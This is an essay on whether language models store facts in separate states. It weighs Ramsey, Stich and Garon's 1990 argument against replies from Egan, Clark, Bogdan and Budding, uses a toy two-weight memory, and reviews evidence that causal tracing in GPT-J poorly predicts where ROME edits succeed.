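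The third requirement is easy to misapply to language models. It requires that models which know a particular fact, such as Merkel's mother tongue, have something in common that other models lack. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both seem to recall facts with the help of MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, but this is a similarity in how they recall facts in general, and a model that had never learned Merkel's mother tongue could share it.

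### Objections and replies

Some critics, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubted that such networks could ever store thousands of propositions. Others pointed out that Henry needs to hear only once where the keys are, while Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues call their networks "tiny toys" and reply that the objection doesn't bear on their thesis, which is only about what would follow if human memory worked this way. They also report that Network A generalized a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. Language models have since removed most of the doubt about whether networks can store that many propositions.

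Three other objections try to find separate states in the network after all.

A neural network might store each proposition separately, but in a form that is hard to find. Similarly, a word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, and someone who understood the system could still erase only that sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out a hidden discrete coding, and that discovering one would leave their own argument "seriously undermined". Their only reply is that the mere possibility of such a coding is no serious threat, so critics must show that it is likely.

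It is reasonable to ask critics for evidence, but failing to notice a discrete coding in a list of weights is weak evidence against one, because if the objection is right, nobody would notice it there. Settling the question requires a systematic search, which tracing and editing now make possible. The concession thus turns a philosophical dispute into one that experiments on networks can help settle.

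Even in Network B, changing 4 of the 73 numbers could remove one proposition and no other, though the paper describing the network doesn't mention this. The first two inputs for the attribute are on for "Fish have eggs" and off for all the other propositions. Each of these inputs has four weights, one for each hidden unit. An editor could change the four weights of one input so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they respond to "Fish have fleas", which the network rejects. Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs" too. Its outputs for the other sixteen propositions would stay exactly the same, because the altered weights multiply zero in those cases.

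This depends on how the inputs happen to encode eggs, and a different code would prevent it. The weights also respond to eggs in general, so the edit could alter the answer to "Cats have eggs", which was not in the training set. The same kind of edit would not work for "Dogs have fur", because other propositions also use each of its inputs. This is far from a discrete coding of the whole set, but it shows that the weights of two networks can differ almost everywhere while a few weights in one of them control a single proposition in the set.

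**Activation patterns may be the beliefs.** When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). These values can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space, and each proposition may have its own point there. The belief that dogs have fur would then be the pattern that occurs when the network processes that proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues answer that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time, so it can't hold thousands of lasting beliefs as activation patterns.

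The reply applies to transformers, although the limit of one pattern at a time does not transfer directly. A transformer has a vector at every token position, and a single vector may carry several attributes of a subject at once. But all of these vectors disappear when the run ends. If experimenters found a direction in activation space that carried only Merkel's mother tongue, they would have separated the fact while the model was using it. They would still have to explain how the weights store it between prompts.

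A network's beliefs may be its dispositions. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce a certain pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur" even when it is processing something else. These dispositions last as long as the weights do, so this view can explain how a belief persists when it is not in use, as in the kangaroo example.

Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Clouseau. His belief about the train or his belief about the hotel may have led him to his conclusion, or he may have reached it some time ago and now simply be reporting it. They see no way to distinguish these cases in terms of dispositions. While the network responds to one proposition, it is also disposed to respond to others, but nothing determines whether those other dispositions contribute to the present response. They call the dispositions "functionally inseparable".

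The argument depends mostly on this reply, and Network A is a poor test of it. The network receives one proposition and gives one verdict. It never uses one proposition to infer another, so it has no episode like Clouseau's, in which either of two stored facts might have led to the conclusion. The overlap between the weights for fins and the weights for fur supports the claim that the dispositions share a physical basis. To show that they are also inseparable in their effects, one would need a system that draws inferences, and would have to check whether reaching an answer from one fact differs from reaching it from another.

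### How much of the argument applies to a transformer

The 1990 thesis of Ramsey and colleagues was conditional. They thought it too early to judge connectionism and did not try to show that people lack beliefs. They expected some readers to reverse the argument and conclude, from their certainty that people have beliefs, that the brain is not a network of this kind. *Belief and cognitive architecture* (1992) describes how Fodor used the plausibility of symbol-based theories to defend the existence of beliefs, just as Ramsey and Stich used connectionism to argue against it.

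They also restricted the argument to networks that meet three conditions. The network must store information widely across its weights and biases. Its hidden units must be subsymbolic, meaning that no single unit stands for anything in particular. And researchers must propose the network as a theory of thinking itself. If it described only the hardware on which thinking runs, beliefs could still exist at a higher level, much as a program has variables even though no component of the chip carries their names.

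This last condition no longer matters when researchers study a transformer to find the facts stored in it, since they aren't proposing it as a theory of how people think. If the argument works, its conclusion is then narrower: a certain model has no separate state for each fact, and nothing follows about people. Whether the model then lacks beliefs depends on whether having beliefs requires propositional modularity. This issue is pressing because *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider the usual ways of matching internal states to such attitudes too fragile for the purpose.

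It is not yet known whether transformers meet the condition on hidden units. The entity cells that *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports would be exceptions, but they would not give each fact a separate state, because the model uses the same Merkel cell to recall every fact about her.

Ramsey and colleagues call a network widely distributed when it is impossible to isolate the representation of particular propositions within its units, weights and biases. Under that definition, the condition that a transformer's facts are distributed already includes the claim that they can't be isolated, which is most of what the argument is meant to prove. Most experimenters use a weaker sense, in which facts are distributed if each is spread over many parts that also serve other facts. Facts distributed in this way can still be separable. For example, in the linear memory that ROME assumes, one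 can subtract a single key-value pair without affecting what the matrix returns for the other keys, provided that the keys are at right angles to each other. Finding a fact spread over many neurons therefore doesn't settle whether any of the three requirements is met, and researchers have to test them directly.

### Whether weights represent anything

Ramsey (2007) later raised a more basic doubt in *Representation Reconsidered*. He recalls that as a graduate student in the 1980s he kept asking how the units and connections of a network were supposed to function as representations, and often the only answer was a shrug and "what else could they be doing?" He argues that anyone who says a physical state represents something must explain how the state serves as a representation in the system, not merely what it causes. He calls this the job-description challenge.

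Ramsey (2007) thinks some theories meet the challenge. If a system solves maze problems by working through an internal model of the maze, parts of the model stand in for parts of the maze, and we can't understand why the method succeeds without recognizing this. He finds nothing comparable in the claim that a network's weights represent what it has learned. In his chapter on this claim, *Tacit representation and its problems*, he traces it to the idea that a system's dispositions are closely linked to knowledge that it represents "inexplicitly" or "tacitly". On this view, the network as a whole encodes its information, with no separate part for each item, and the evidence for the encoding is that the network behaves correctly. Ramsey replies that this confuses representing something with being disposed to behave in a certain way.

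Ordinary objects have dispositions too, so counting every disposition as a representation leads to absurd results. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book *Representation Reconsidered*, points out that copy machines would know how to collate paper and vases would represent the fact that they break when struck. Grush (2008), in a review with the same title as the book, explains the other half of the argument, which is that researchers' explanations would lose nothing if they described a network's dispositions without calling them representations.

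On this view, the weights in the Merkel example dispose the model to produce "German" in a certain range of circumstances, and saying that they represent Merkel's mother tongue adds nothing. Success with reworded prompts would not refute Ramsey, because he could describe it as a broader disposition.

In 1990 he and his colleagues accepted that Network A stored information about sixteen propositions, and asked whether it had a separate state for each one. In his later book he questions whether weights have contents at all. These questions are independent. Each vase in a row can break without the rest, so the vases have separate dispositions, but none of them represents anything. A network could also represent many facts without having a separate state for any of them. Experiments that change or suppress one fact at a time bear on whether the states are separate. They can't show whether the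 weights have contents, because a disposition that represented nothing would respond to these interventions in the same way.

Critics of the book mostly argue that more systems pass Ramsey's test than he allows. He accepts that theories that explain thinking as computation over symbols posit genuine representations, but denies that most connectionist theories do. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, objects that connectionists and neuroscientists also explain successful behaviour by internal models that stand in for the world. If he is right, parts of a neural network can count as representations when the system uses them as such models. His examples are patterns of activity, such as the firing of cells that respond to edges in a scene. In a transformer, his objection would give more support to counting the vector at Merkel's name as a representation, since later layers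 use it to produce the answer, than to counting the weights that store the fact between prompts.

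## The view that facts can be separate while their storage is spread out

On the third view, a network can store many facts in the same weights, and each fact can still have its own effects, provided that the network looks them up with sufficiently different keys. This view rejects the assumption that a fact can be separate from others only if it has its own place in the network. Localists share that assumption and look for each fact's place. Ramsey, Stich and Garon share it too. They found no such places in Network A and concluded that it had no separate state for each proposition.

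### A memory with two weights

Suppose a memory has two weights, w = (3, 1). Given a key, it multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the results. The key (1, 1) returns 3 + 1 = 4, and the key (1, −1) returns 3 − 1 = 2. Both answers depend on both weights, so neither answer is stored in a single weight.

Suppose an editor wants the key (1, 1) to return 0. The smallest change that achieves this is to add (−2, −2) to the weights, which gives w' = (1, −1). Both weights change, but the key (1, −1) still returns 2 because the two changes cancel out for that key. The key (1, 0), which was not the target of the edit, used to return 3 and now returns 1.

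The difference lies in how much the keys overlap. To measure the overlap of two keys, multiply their matching numbers and add the results. The overlap of (1, 1) with (1, −1) is 0, its overlap with (1, 0) is 1, and its overlap with itself is 2. If k is the edited key and q any other key, this kind of edit has the effect

change in the answer to q = change in the answer to k × (q · k) / (k · k)

For (1, 0) this is −4 × 1/2 = −2. The answer for a key that overlaps less with (1, 1), such as (1, −0.8), moves only from 2.2 to 1.8. The degree to which two facts are separate therefore depends on how much their keys overlap, not on how many weights an answer uses.

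The editor could also have protected (1, 0) by adding (0, −4), but (1, −1) would then have suffered:

| Key | Original answer | After adding (−2, −2) | After adding (0, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

No edit to these two weights can change the answer for (1, 1) and preserve both of the others, because the key (1, 0) is the average of the other two keys and its answer is therefore always the average of theirs. With enough weights, an editor can compensate for overlap between keys, and here a third weight is enough. Let the weights be (3, 1, 0) and the keys (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which return 4, 2 and 3 as before. Adding (−2, −2, 2) to the weights changes the 4 to 0 and leaves the 2 and the 3 unchanged, even though the edited key still overlaps with (1, 0, 1).

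The two-weight memory is like one row of the matrix that ROME edits, reduced to two neurons. Real MLP layers have thousands of neurons, so they can have many more keys that barely overlap, and ROME's formula compensates for activity that many inputs share. But if a layer is used to recall more facts than it has neurons, their keys can't all be independent, and some edits will affect other facts.

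Edits to real models disturb related facts. ROME edits, for example, cause small losses on neighbouring subjects, as expected if a model separates facts well but imperfectly.

### Effects without a place of their own

Egan objects to the step in the 1990 argument from "no discrete part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing". The step is valid only if a representation must be a discrete part of the network to have effects. Ramsey and his co-authors would therefore have to show that distributed representations have no effects in a network, and Egan points out that they don't try to.

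In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel tried to refute the argument with an actual network. They take the argument's central idea to be that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes their counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which one representation can be added or deleted, though its encoding is spread out.

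The two-weight memory shows how two items can be stored in the same weights without affecting each other's recall. Its weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). When the memory receives the key (1, 1), (2, 2) supplies the whole answer of 4 and (1, −1) contributes 1 − 1 = 0. When it receives the key (1, −1), (1, −1) supplies the whole answer of 2 and (2, 2) contributes 0. Both weights are used for each key, but only one stored item affects the answer. The edit that changed 4 to 0 removed exactly (2, 2) and left (1, −1) in place.

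A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that such a memory isn't really distributed. It can also be described by two different numbers, the amount of (1, 1) in the weights and the amount of (1, −1), and each item then has a number to itself. On this objection, both items are spread across the same weights, and they are separate only in the second description, where neither is spread out.

The objection is correct about the memory, but it does little to support the original argument. Coding by directions is the kind of hidden discrete coding that Ramsey and his co-authors conceded would undermine their case. The objection does mean that defenders of the third view have to find such directions in trained models, since a memory designed to have them is no evidence that training produces them.

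Egan also argues that beliefs could have effects even if the best theory of the network never mentioned the structures that realize them. She compares them to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists can say causes the condition even if the chemical structure that realizes the gene has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is poor because biochemists had traced the disease to a single altered amino acid in haemoglobin decades before she wrote, making it a clear case of a cause with a precise location. Her general point still holds, as the scattered computer file shows. But geneticists had independent evidence that the gene acts as a unit. Egan shows that a belief could be separate at one level and scattered at another, but she leaves open whether any network contains such a belief.

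One could also reply more modestly by conceding that nobody can readily identify symbols in the network. A description of its weights and a description of its beliefs might then supplement each other by covering different aspects of the network, so we couldn't quickly infer from missing symbols that it has no beliefs. But this gives no reason to think that the description of its beliefs is accurate, and the question about Network A was whether anything inside it corresponds to one proposition and not another.

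### Clark's counterfactual test and Stich's reply

In *Radical Ascent* (1991), the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with the 1990 paper that it must be possible to say whether a particular belief caused a particular action. He thought this was possible even if the belief had no distinct state of its own in the network. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991).

Clark's proposal has two stages, and he called it a "dog-legged" manoeuvre because it changes direction between them. The first stage establishes that something is a believer, which for Clark requires at least a grasp of the relevant concepts and a conscious mental life. The second identifies its effective beliefs by asking what would have happened without them. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing there was a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur,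 so only the first belief was a cause of the call. The second stage doesn't depend on consciousness, so we can apply it to facts in a language model without deciding whether the model is a believer.

Stich answers with the example of Inspector Clouseau, who could infer that the butler is lying either from the closed hotel or from the cancelled train. Suppose he inferred it from the train alone, without thinking of the hotel. If he had lacked the belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, because people often have several beliefs that could each lead to the same conclusion.

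This is a sound objection to the simple test. One possible repair relies on the kind of fact the test was supposed to establish, that the belief about the hotel was idle. If we suppose that this belief stays idle, as it did in fact, while the belief about the train is missing, Clouseau fails to draw the conclusion and the test gives the right result. Applying the repaired test therefore requires knowing something about what went on inside Clouseau.

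Clark's test is also ambiguous when beliefs share weights, because "if the network had not stored this item" can describe more than one alternative network. In the two-weight memory, an editor can remove the original answer to (1, 1) by adding (−2, −2) or by adding (0, −4). The first edit changes the answer to (1, 0) and the second doesn't, so whether that answer depended on the removed item depends on how the editor removed it. Clark could count only the smallest change, but he would then need a measure of size, and the edits can rank differently under different measures. His test works best where the items are already well separated and every reasonable way of removing one has much the same effect on the rest.

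### Whether common sense requires a particular architecture

Some critics deny that everyday talk about beliefs has any implications for how a brain or network stores them. On Egan's version of this view, which she calls minimalism, people take beliefs to be internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour, but share no view about what realizes those states. Her evidence comes partly from developmental psychology. Children can use the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have a theory of how such states must be built. Adults largely agree about who believes what, even though they have very different ideas, or none, about what beliefs are made of.

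Minimalism still leaves a few ways for common sense to be wrong. Egan imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. Its behaviour could be described in terms of beliefs, but none of it would come from the robot's own beliefs. She thinks only far-fetched discoveries like this would clearly refute common sense.

However, people can be committed to something without having an opinion about it. A child who expects a dropped cup to fall has no theory of gravity, but the expectation would be false in a world without gravity. Similarly, if everyday explanations assume that one of Clouseau's beliefs can be active while another is idle, they rule out any mechanism where this distinction doesn't apply, even if nobody has noticed. Egan accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, so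 her minimalism works only if distributed networks can satisfy that commitment. Surveys of what people think about the mind can't show that they can.

Bogdan argues in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that if common sense requires only that some architecture implement separate beliefs, its commitment is too shallow for connectionism to refute. Distributed networks could refute it if it required the architecture itself to contain discrete, sentence-like structures, but he finds no good evidence that it requires anything so specific.

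Bogdan looks for such evidence in introspection and in how people ascribe beliefs. When he observes his own spontaneous thinking, he finds mostly loose and shifting associations. His thoughts look like sentences once he has put them into words, but that is evidence about the output, not the process behind it. Belief ascriptions are no more informative. A speaker can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whatever language he speaks, if any. Bogdan calls the missing step from such ascriptions to structures in the head "the gap problem" and doubts that anyone can solve it.

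The evidence against sentence-like structures is persuasive, but the other half of the dilemma is weaker. Requiring that some architecture implement separate beliefs is shallow only if every plausible architecture could do so. If one kind of network could not, then discovering that people have such networks would refute common sense. Ramsey and his co-authors claimed this about distributed networks, so Bogdan can't dismiss their argument without examining whether they were right about the networks.

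Clark later went further than either of them in *Dealing in Futures*, which compares sentences about beliefs with sentences about protein folding or cooking. Nobody expects to find those sentences written inside a protein or a meal. In his view, to say that someone believes something is to describe a wide range of things they can do, which may depend on many specialized networks in the brain. The belief belongs to the whole person and not to any subsystem. This fits the evidence he cites from patients with brain damage, whose abilities break down in ways nobody would expect from everyday talk. But if every belief belongs to the whole system, it is harder to say why one belief and not another caused a particular action. Clark would need something like his counterfactual test again, and Stich's objection would apply to it.

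By then Stich had different doubts about the argument. Even if common sense makes many false claims about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. To draw that conclusion, one needs a theory of what words in a mistaken theory refer to. If a few errors were enough to leave a word without a reference, almost nothing that current theories describe would exist, but if no amount of error were enough, one could say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen. Stich had once hoped for a theory between these extremes. He came to think that there is no correct theory for such cases, and that the claim that beliefs don't exist is very probably neither true nor false.

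These disputes affect what we could conclude about belief if a network had no separate states, but they don't settle whether a language model can change, lose or use one fact independently of the others.

### Davies's account of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies offers a way to ask this without looking for sentences in the network. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to language models. Davies was looking for something between knowing a rule explicitly and merely behaving as the rule describes. A program with the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in its database knows it explicitly. The behaviour of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs could fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and equally well a rule about pupil shape, so behaviour alone doesn't show which rule, if either, guides the network.

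Tacit knowledge requires a causal structure that explains a whole pattern of responses. Budding illustrates this with a toy network that receives sentences about tourist attractions and answers "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorized every sentence separately, or it might have one internal process that produces "Paris" for all sentences about the Eiffel Tower and another that produces "Berlin" for all sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. The two networks could give identical answers, but an experimenter could tell them apart by intervening. Changing one process in the memorizing network would alter the answer to one sentence, while changing the shared process for the Eiffel Tower would alter the answers to all the sentences about it.

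Davies sets three conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings, a condition Budding calls semantic description. Second, responses that belong to the same pattern must have a common cause, a condition known as causal systematicity. Third, inputs with the same meaning must share a property that leads the network to process them the same way. Davies calls this syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

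Davies thought that distributed networks failed the last condition. Their pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from their pattern in "a cup of coffee", so all inputs about coffee may have nothing in common, and nothing guarantees that a common process handles them. According to Egan, Davies turned this into another argument against belief. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, uses one grasp of the concept of a bachelor twice. Davies takes this to require a common inner mechanism, and concludes that beings with distributed networks for minds would not be thinkers. Egan replies that common sense has no view about how people grasp concepts. Her reply is about what counts as a thinker, so it doesn't help establish whether a network has the common mechanism.

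### Budding's case for tacit knowledge in language models

Budding thinks the last condition is too strict. She argues that in a language model it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have nearby vectors, because the model can then recognize them and process them in similar ways. She attributes this grouping to the embedding layer, which supplies each token's starting vector.

For many factual prompts, the model comes closer to Davies's original condition than her argument requires. Two prompts that contain "Eiffel Tower" generally share the same tokens for the name, and those tokens have the same starting vectors, apart from any adjustment for position. Context makes the patterns diverge only in later layers. Descriptions that don't use the name are harder because they share none of its tokens. That may be why the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue failed when the prompt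 identified her by a film.

Closeness also creates a problem, because similar subjects have nearby vectors too. If the model used the same process whenever vectors were close, the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate might share one, and the facts about them would not be separate. To keep facts separate, the model must put different sentences about one subject closer together than sentences about different subjects, which is the condition on overlapping keys from the two-weight memory. Budding's weaker condition is compatible with separate facts only if the model also keeps the keys of different subjects far enough apart.

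Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from the editing experiments by Meng and colleagues. If a model has one common cause for all its answers about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing that cause should change all of those answers and no others. ROME edits come close to this, since they usually carry over to rewordings and mostly spare unrelated facts. She concludes that the edited MLP module works as "a kind of causal common factor", and describes the evidence as compelling but preliminary.

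In Budding's argument, causal tracing is supposed to find the structure that represents a fact, and editing is supposed to confirm that this structure causes the answers. She acknowledges the difficulty, raised by Hase and colleagues, that edits elsewhere in the model can work about as well as edits at the location tracing identifies. Tracing may therefore fail to locate the common cause, which might extend over several layers. She also allows that the causes of different facts may not be clearly separate, because the same neurons take part in many processes.

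If tracing fails, she would have to give up the claim that a particular MLP module was the common cause of the model's original answers. Those answers could still have some common cause, and the results on rewordings would still show that sentences about the Eiffel Tower pass through a stage where a single change can affect all of them.

But an edit might create a common cause instead of finding one. Before the edit, a model might have produced "Paris" by one route for some phrasings and by another route for others. ROME could then write "Rome" into a layer that both routes pass through, strongly enough to override them. The edit would carry over to rewordings, as it does in the experiments, even though the original fact had no common cause. Davies's own standard strengthens this objection. In a passage that Egan quotes, he says that a common mechanism has to be what takes the system from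 the inputs to the outputs according to the rule, and that it is not enough for it to "figure as a component somewhere along the way".

Removing something already in the model would be a better test here, as it would be for the localist claim. If the model then lost the Eiffel Tower's location in every phrasing, but kept the tower's height and the Brandenburg Gate's location, that would be evidence of tacit knowledge of the original fact. The comparison with the tower's height is necessary because ROME's key identifies only the subject. Without that comparison, the common cause might be shared by everything the model has learned about the Eiffel Tower, in which case the test would distinguish subjects but not facts.

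Even a positive result would show only that a model has tacit knowledge, and Budding leaves aside whether that is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Critics have pointed out that people are often unaware of their tacit knowledge and use it only for particular tasks, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use their beliefs in many contexts. Similarly, a model's completions about the Eiffel Tower could all have a common cause even if the model could not use the fact in an inference.

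### Whether dispositions come too cheaply

A defender of Ramsey could best reply that the third view makes separate facts too easy to find. The two-weight memory returns a number for every possible key. For (5, 7) it returns 22, which nobody stored, and an editor could change that answer as easily as any other. If every such disposition counted as a stored fact, two weights would store infinitely many facts. Ramsey's later complaint about vases that "represent" their own fragility also applies here, because the memory's tendency to return 22 need not be a state that does anything.

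The weights can also be divided into separate items in more than one way. The weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1), and also of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The first division suits a memory that receives the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second suits one that receives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights alone do not determine which division to use. A critic can therefore say that the separate items come from the analyst.

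This is a serious problem for a memory considered by itself, but an MLP layer receives its keys from earlier layers, which produce particular patterns for Merkel's name and for other names. These keys give a reason to prefer one division over another that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. They also exclude most of the infinitely many spurious facts, since there may be no text that produces the corresponding keys. But a separate fact is then a state of the layer's weights together with whatever produces the keys, rather than of the weights alone, and it would stop being separate if further training made the keys more alike.

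The view still has to explain how one disposition can be causally active while another is idle. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (2026), a conceptual essay on ICLR Blogposts, maintains that "A fact is not stored; it is enacted", meaning that a network knows something because its computations reliably produce it. If a fact is nothing more than that, Ramsey can ask what it would mean for the fact to be idle. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* connects a modified version of Davies's account with the idea that one underlying structure can support several dispositions, and suggests that a rule might be psychologically real without having effects of its own. This would preserve the reality of tacit knowledge but give up the requirement that Clouseau's case illustrates, that one stored fact can be active while another is idle.

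We can do better in the two-weight memory, because we can calculate what each item contributes. For the key (1, 1), the part (1, −1) contributes nothing, so it is idle in a clear sense. But for the key (1, 0), the part (2, 2) contributes 2 and the part (1, −1) contributes 1, so both are active and neither alone produces the answer of 3. Overlap therefore limits how far a fact can be idle, just as it limits how far an editor can change that fact alone. Transformers add a further complication, because their later layers don't simply add up what they receive. A small contribution from an unrelated fact might disappear before it affects the answer, or it might change which of two candidates the model outputs.

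## Whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

Localists and Budding both use successful edits to confirm what tracing has found. However, Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing only on average across facts. In GPT-2 XL, the average tracing effect and average editing success both peaked in the middle layers. This could happen even if the facts with the strongest traces at a layer were no easier to edit there than other facts, so Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

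### The comparison in GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J and 652 facts from CounterFact. These are the facts GPT-J completed correctly, roughly a third of a sample containing about a tenth of the dataset.

For each fact and each layer, they measured a fractional tracing effect, restoring the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time:

fractional tracing effect = [P(o, restored) − P(o, noise)] / [P(o, clean) − P(o, noise)]

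In an example from Hase and colleagues, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, but only 0.001 when noise is added to the name. Suppose that restoring the MLP outputs around layer 6 raises the second probability to 0.462 (an invented value). The fractional effect is then (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5, meaning that half of the lost probability is recovered. Dividing by the total drop puts all facts on the same scale, whatever probability the model originally gave the answer. Hase and colleagues computed the effect at every token and kept the largest value for each layer.

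They then used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing one layer at a time: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28. They measured success with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = [P(new answer, after) − P(new answer, before)] / [1 − P(new answer, before)]

A score of 1 means that the new answer has become certain, and 0 means that the edit did nothing.

Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, did not tend to have higher rewrite scores there. The correlation was −0.13, which is weak and negative. It should be positive if tracing shows where a fact is stored and edits work best where the fact is stored. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

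Hase and colleagues also pooled all the layers and calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores (R²) could be predicted from the choice of layer and from the tracing effect. The layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect to the layer explained only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation.

Tracing barely improved predictions of edit success even for the 74 facts whose traces were most concentrated, raising R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. For these facts, at most three layers besides the peak reached half of its height. This result counts against the explanation that tracing fails because facts are spread so widely that every layer holds part of them, which would mean no layer is the wrong one to edit. A blocking test, which sets MLP outputs at the name to zero and measures how much of the answer's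 probability disappears, did not predict the success of edits either.

### Other things an editor might want to do

Knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing it than with writing in a false answer, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task. Their example is a prompt about the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid. In the original task, the editor makes GPT-J answer "Sweden" instead of "Spain". In Tracing Reversal, the target is whatever GPT-J answers when noise is added to the university's name. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain", and Fact Amplification raises it further. In Fact Forcing, the editor makes the model answer "Spain" even though noise is added to the name, so the input and target are the same as in causal tracing.

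The study paired each task with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers that tracing had restored. In every combination, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer already predicted.

Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, the one partial success, produced that maximum. R² rose from 0.697 to 0.724 when one layer was fine-tuned and from 0.634 to 0.666 with five. With ROME and MEMIT, the gain was below 0.01. Fact Amplification has the same target but adds no noise to the name, and its gains with fine-tuning were only about 0.01, so Hase and colleagues attribute Fact Forcing's better result to the noise. This suggests that tracing partly measures how a model responds to a noised name, which fits Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise pushes models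 into unusual states. But noise can't fully explain the mismatch, because the blocking test used none.

Fact Erasure measures how well an edit suppresses a fact. Testing the localist view or Budding's argument requires removing the fact, and an editor can make "Spain" less likely without removing anything, by adding a vector that lowers its probability. With ROME and MEMIT, tracing made no statistically detectable difference to how well erasure could be predicted, but this result doesn't show whether the original fact was at the traced layer.

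### How much there was to predict

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Almost every edit succeeded, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. This lack of variation also affects how to interpret the 0.947.

The paper's appendix reports a root-mean-square error of 0.073 for predictions based on the layer alone. By a rough calculation, this error and the R² of 0.947 imply a total variance of about 0.073² / (1 − 0.947) ≈ 0.10. If all layers but the last average between 0.96 and 1, the last layer must average close to zero to produce this variance, and differences among the other layers contribute less than 1% of the variation between layers. The effect of layer choice in this regression therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between the last layer and the others.

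When other words follow the subject in the prompt, a ROME edit at the last MLP layer fails wherever the model stores the fact. ROME searches for a new output at the subject's last token, and attention has to carry the effect from there to the end of the prompt. There is no attention after the last MLP layer, so the new output can't affect the answer.

A fairer test sets the differences between layers aside and asks how much of the remaining variation tracing explains. For the rewrite score, the layer leaves 5.3% of the variation unexplained, and tracing accounts for about a fiftieth of that. Hase and colleagues also scored how far each edit carried over to rewordings (the paraphrase score) and how far it left similar subjects alone (the neighbourhood score). Both vary much more within each layer, so a ceiling is less likely to hide a relationship:

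| ROME edits in GPT-J | R², layer alone | R², tracing alone | R², both | Share of the leftover variation explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 | about 2% |
| Paraphrase score | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 | about 3% |
| Neighbourhood score | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 | about 0.5% |
| Average of the three | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 | about 2% |

Even these small shares aren't necessarily evidence for tracing, because R² doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. The average of the three scores had a somewhat negative correlation with tracing at most layers. When Hase and colleagues used only the trace at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edit, they found no positive correlation between tracing and the rewrite score at any layer.

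The result also holds for another model and another dataset. In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about two percentage points of explained variance, again in Fact Forcing. On zSRE, a dataset of ordinary questions, rewrite scores varied about twice as much within layers as on CounterFact, but their correlations with tracing were still near zero. The ceiling on rewrite scores therefore undermines the claim that the choice of layer is hugely important, but it does not explain why tracing predicts edit success so poorly. Measured as a share of the variance that the layer leaves unexplained, tracing does better only in Fact Forcing, where it explains about 9% with fine-tuning.

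Another weakness is that the correlations compare different facts at the same layer, whereas an editor wants to compare different layers for the same fact. Some facts may be harder than others to edit at any layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* notes that traces tend to be sharper for facts the model is confident about. If those facts are also harder to edit, they would lower the correlation even if editing each fact worked best at the layer with its strongest trace.

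The traces are also unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the Space Needle's city to layer 18 with one wording and to layer 14 with another, and its results for the Eiffel Tower varied in a similar way. Hase and colleagues found that the peaks also shift with the number of layers restored at once, especially near the two ends of the network. If traces can move by several layers for such reasons, they would predict poorly where to edit even if every fact did have its own layer.

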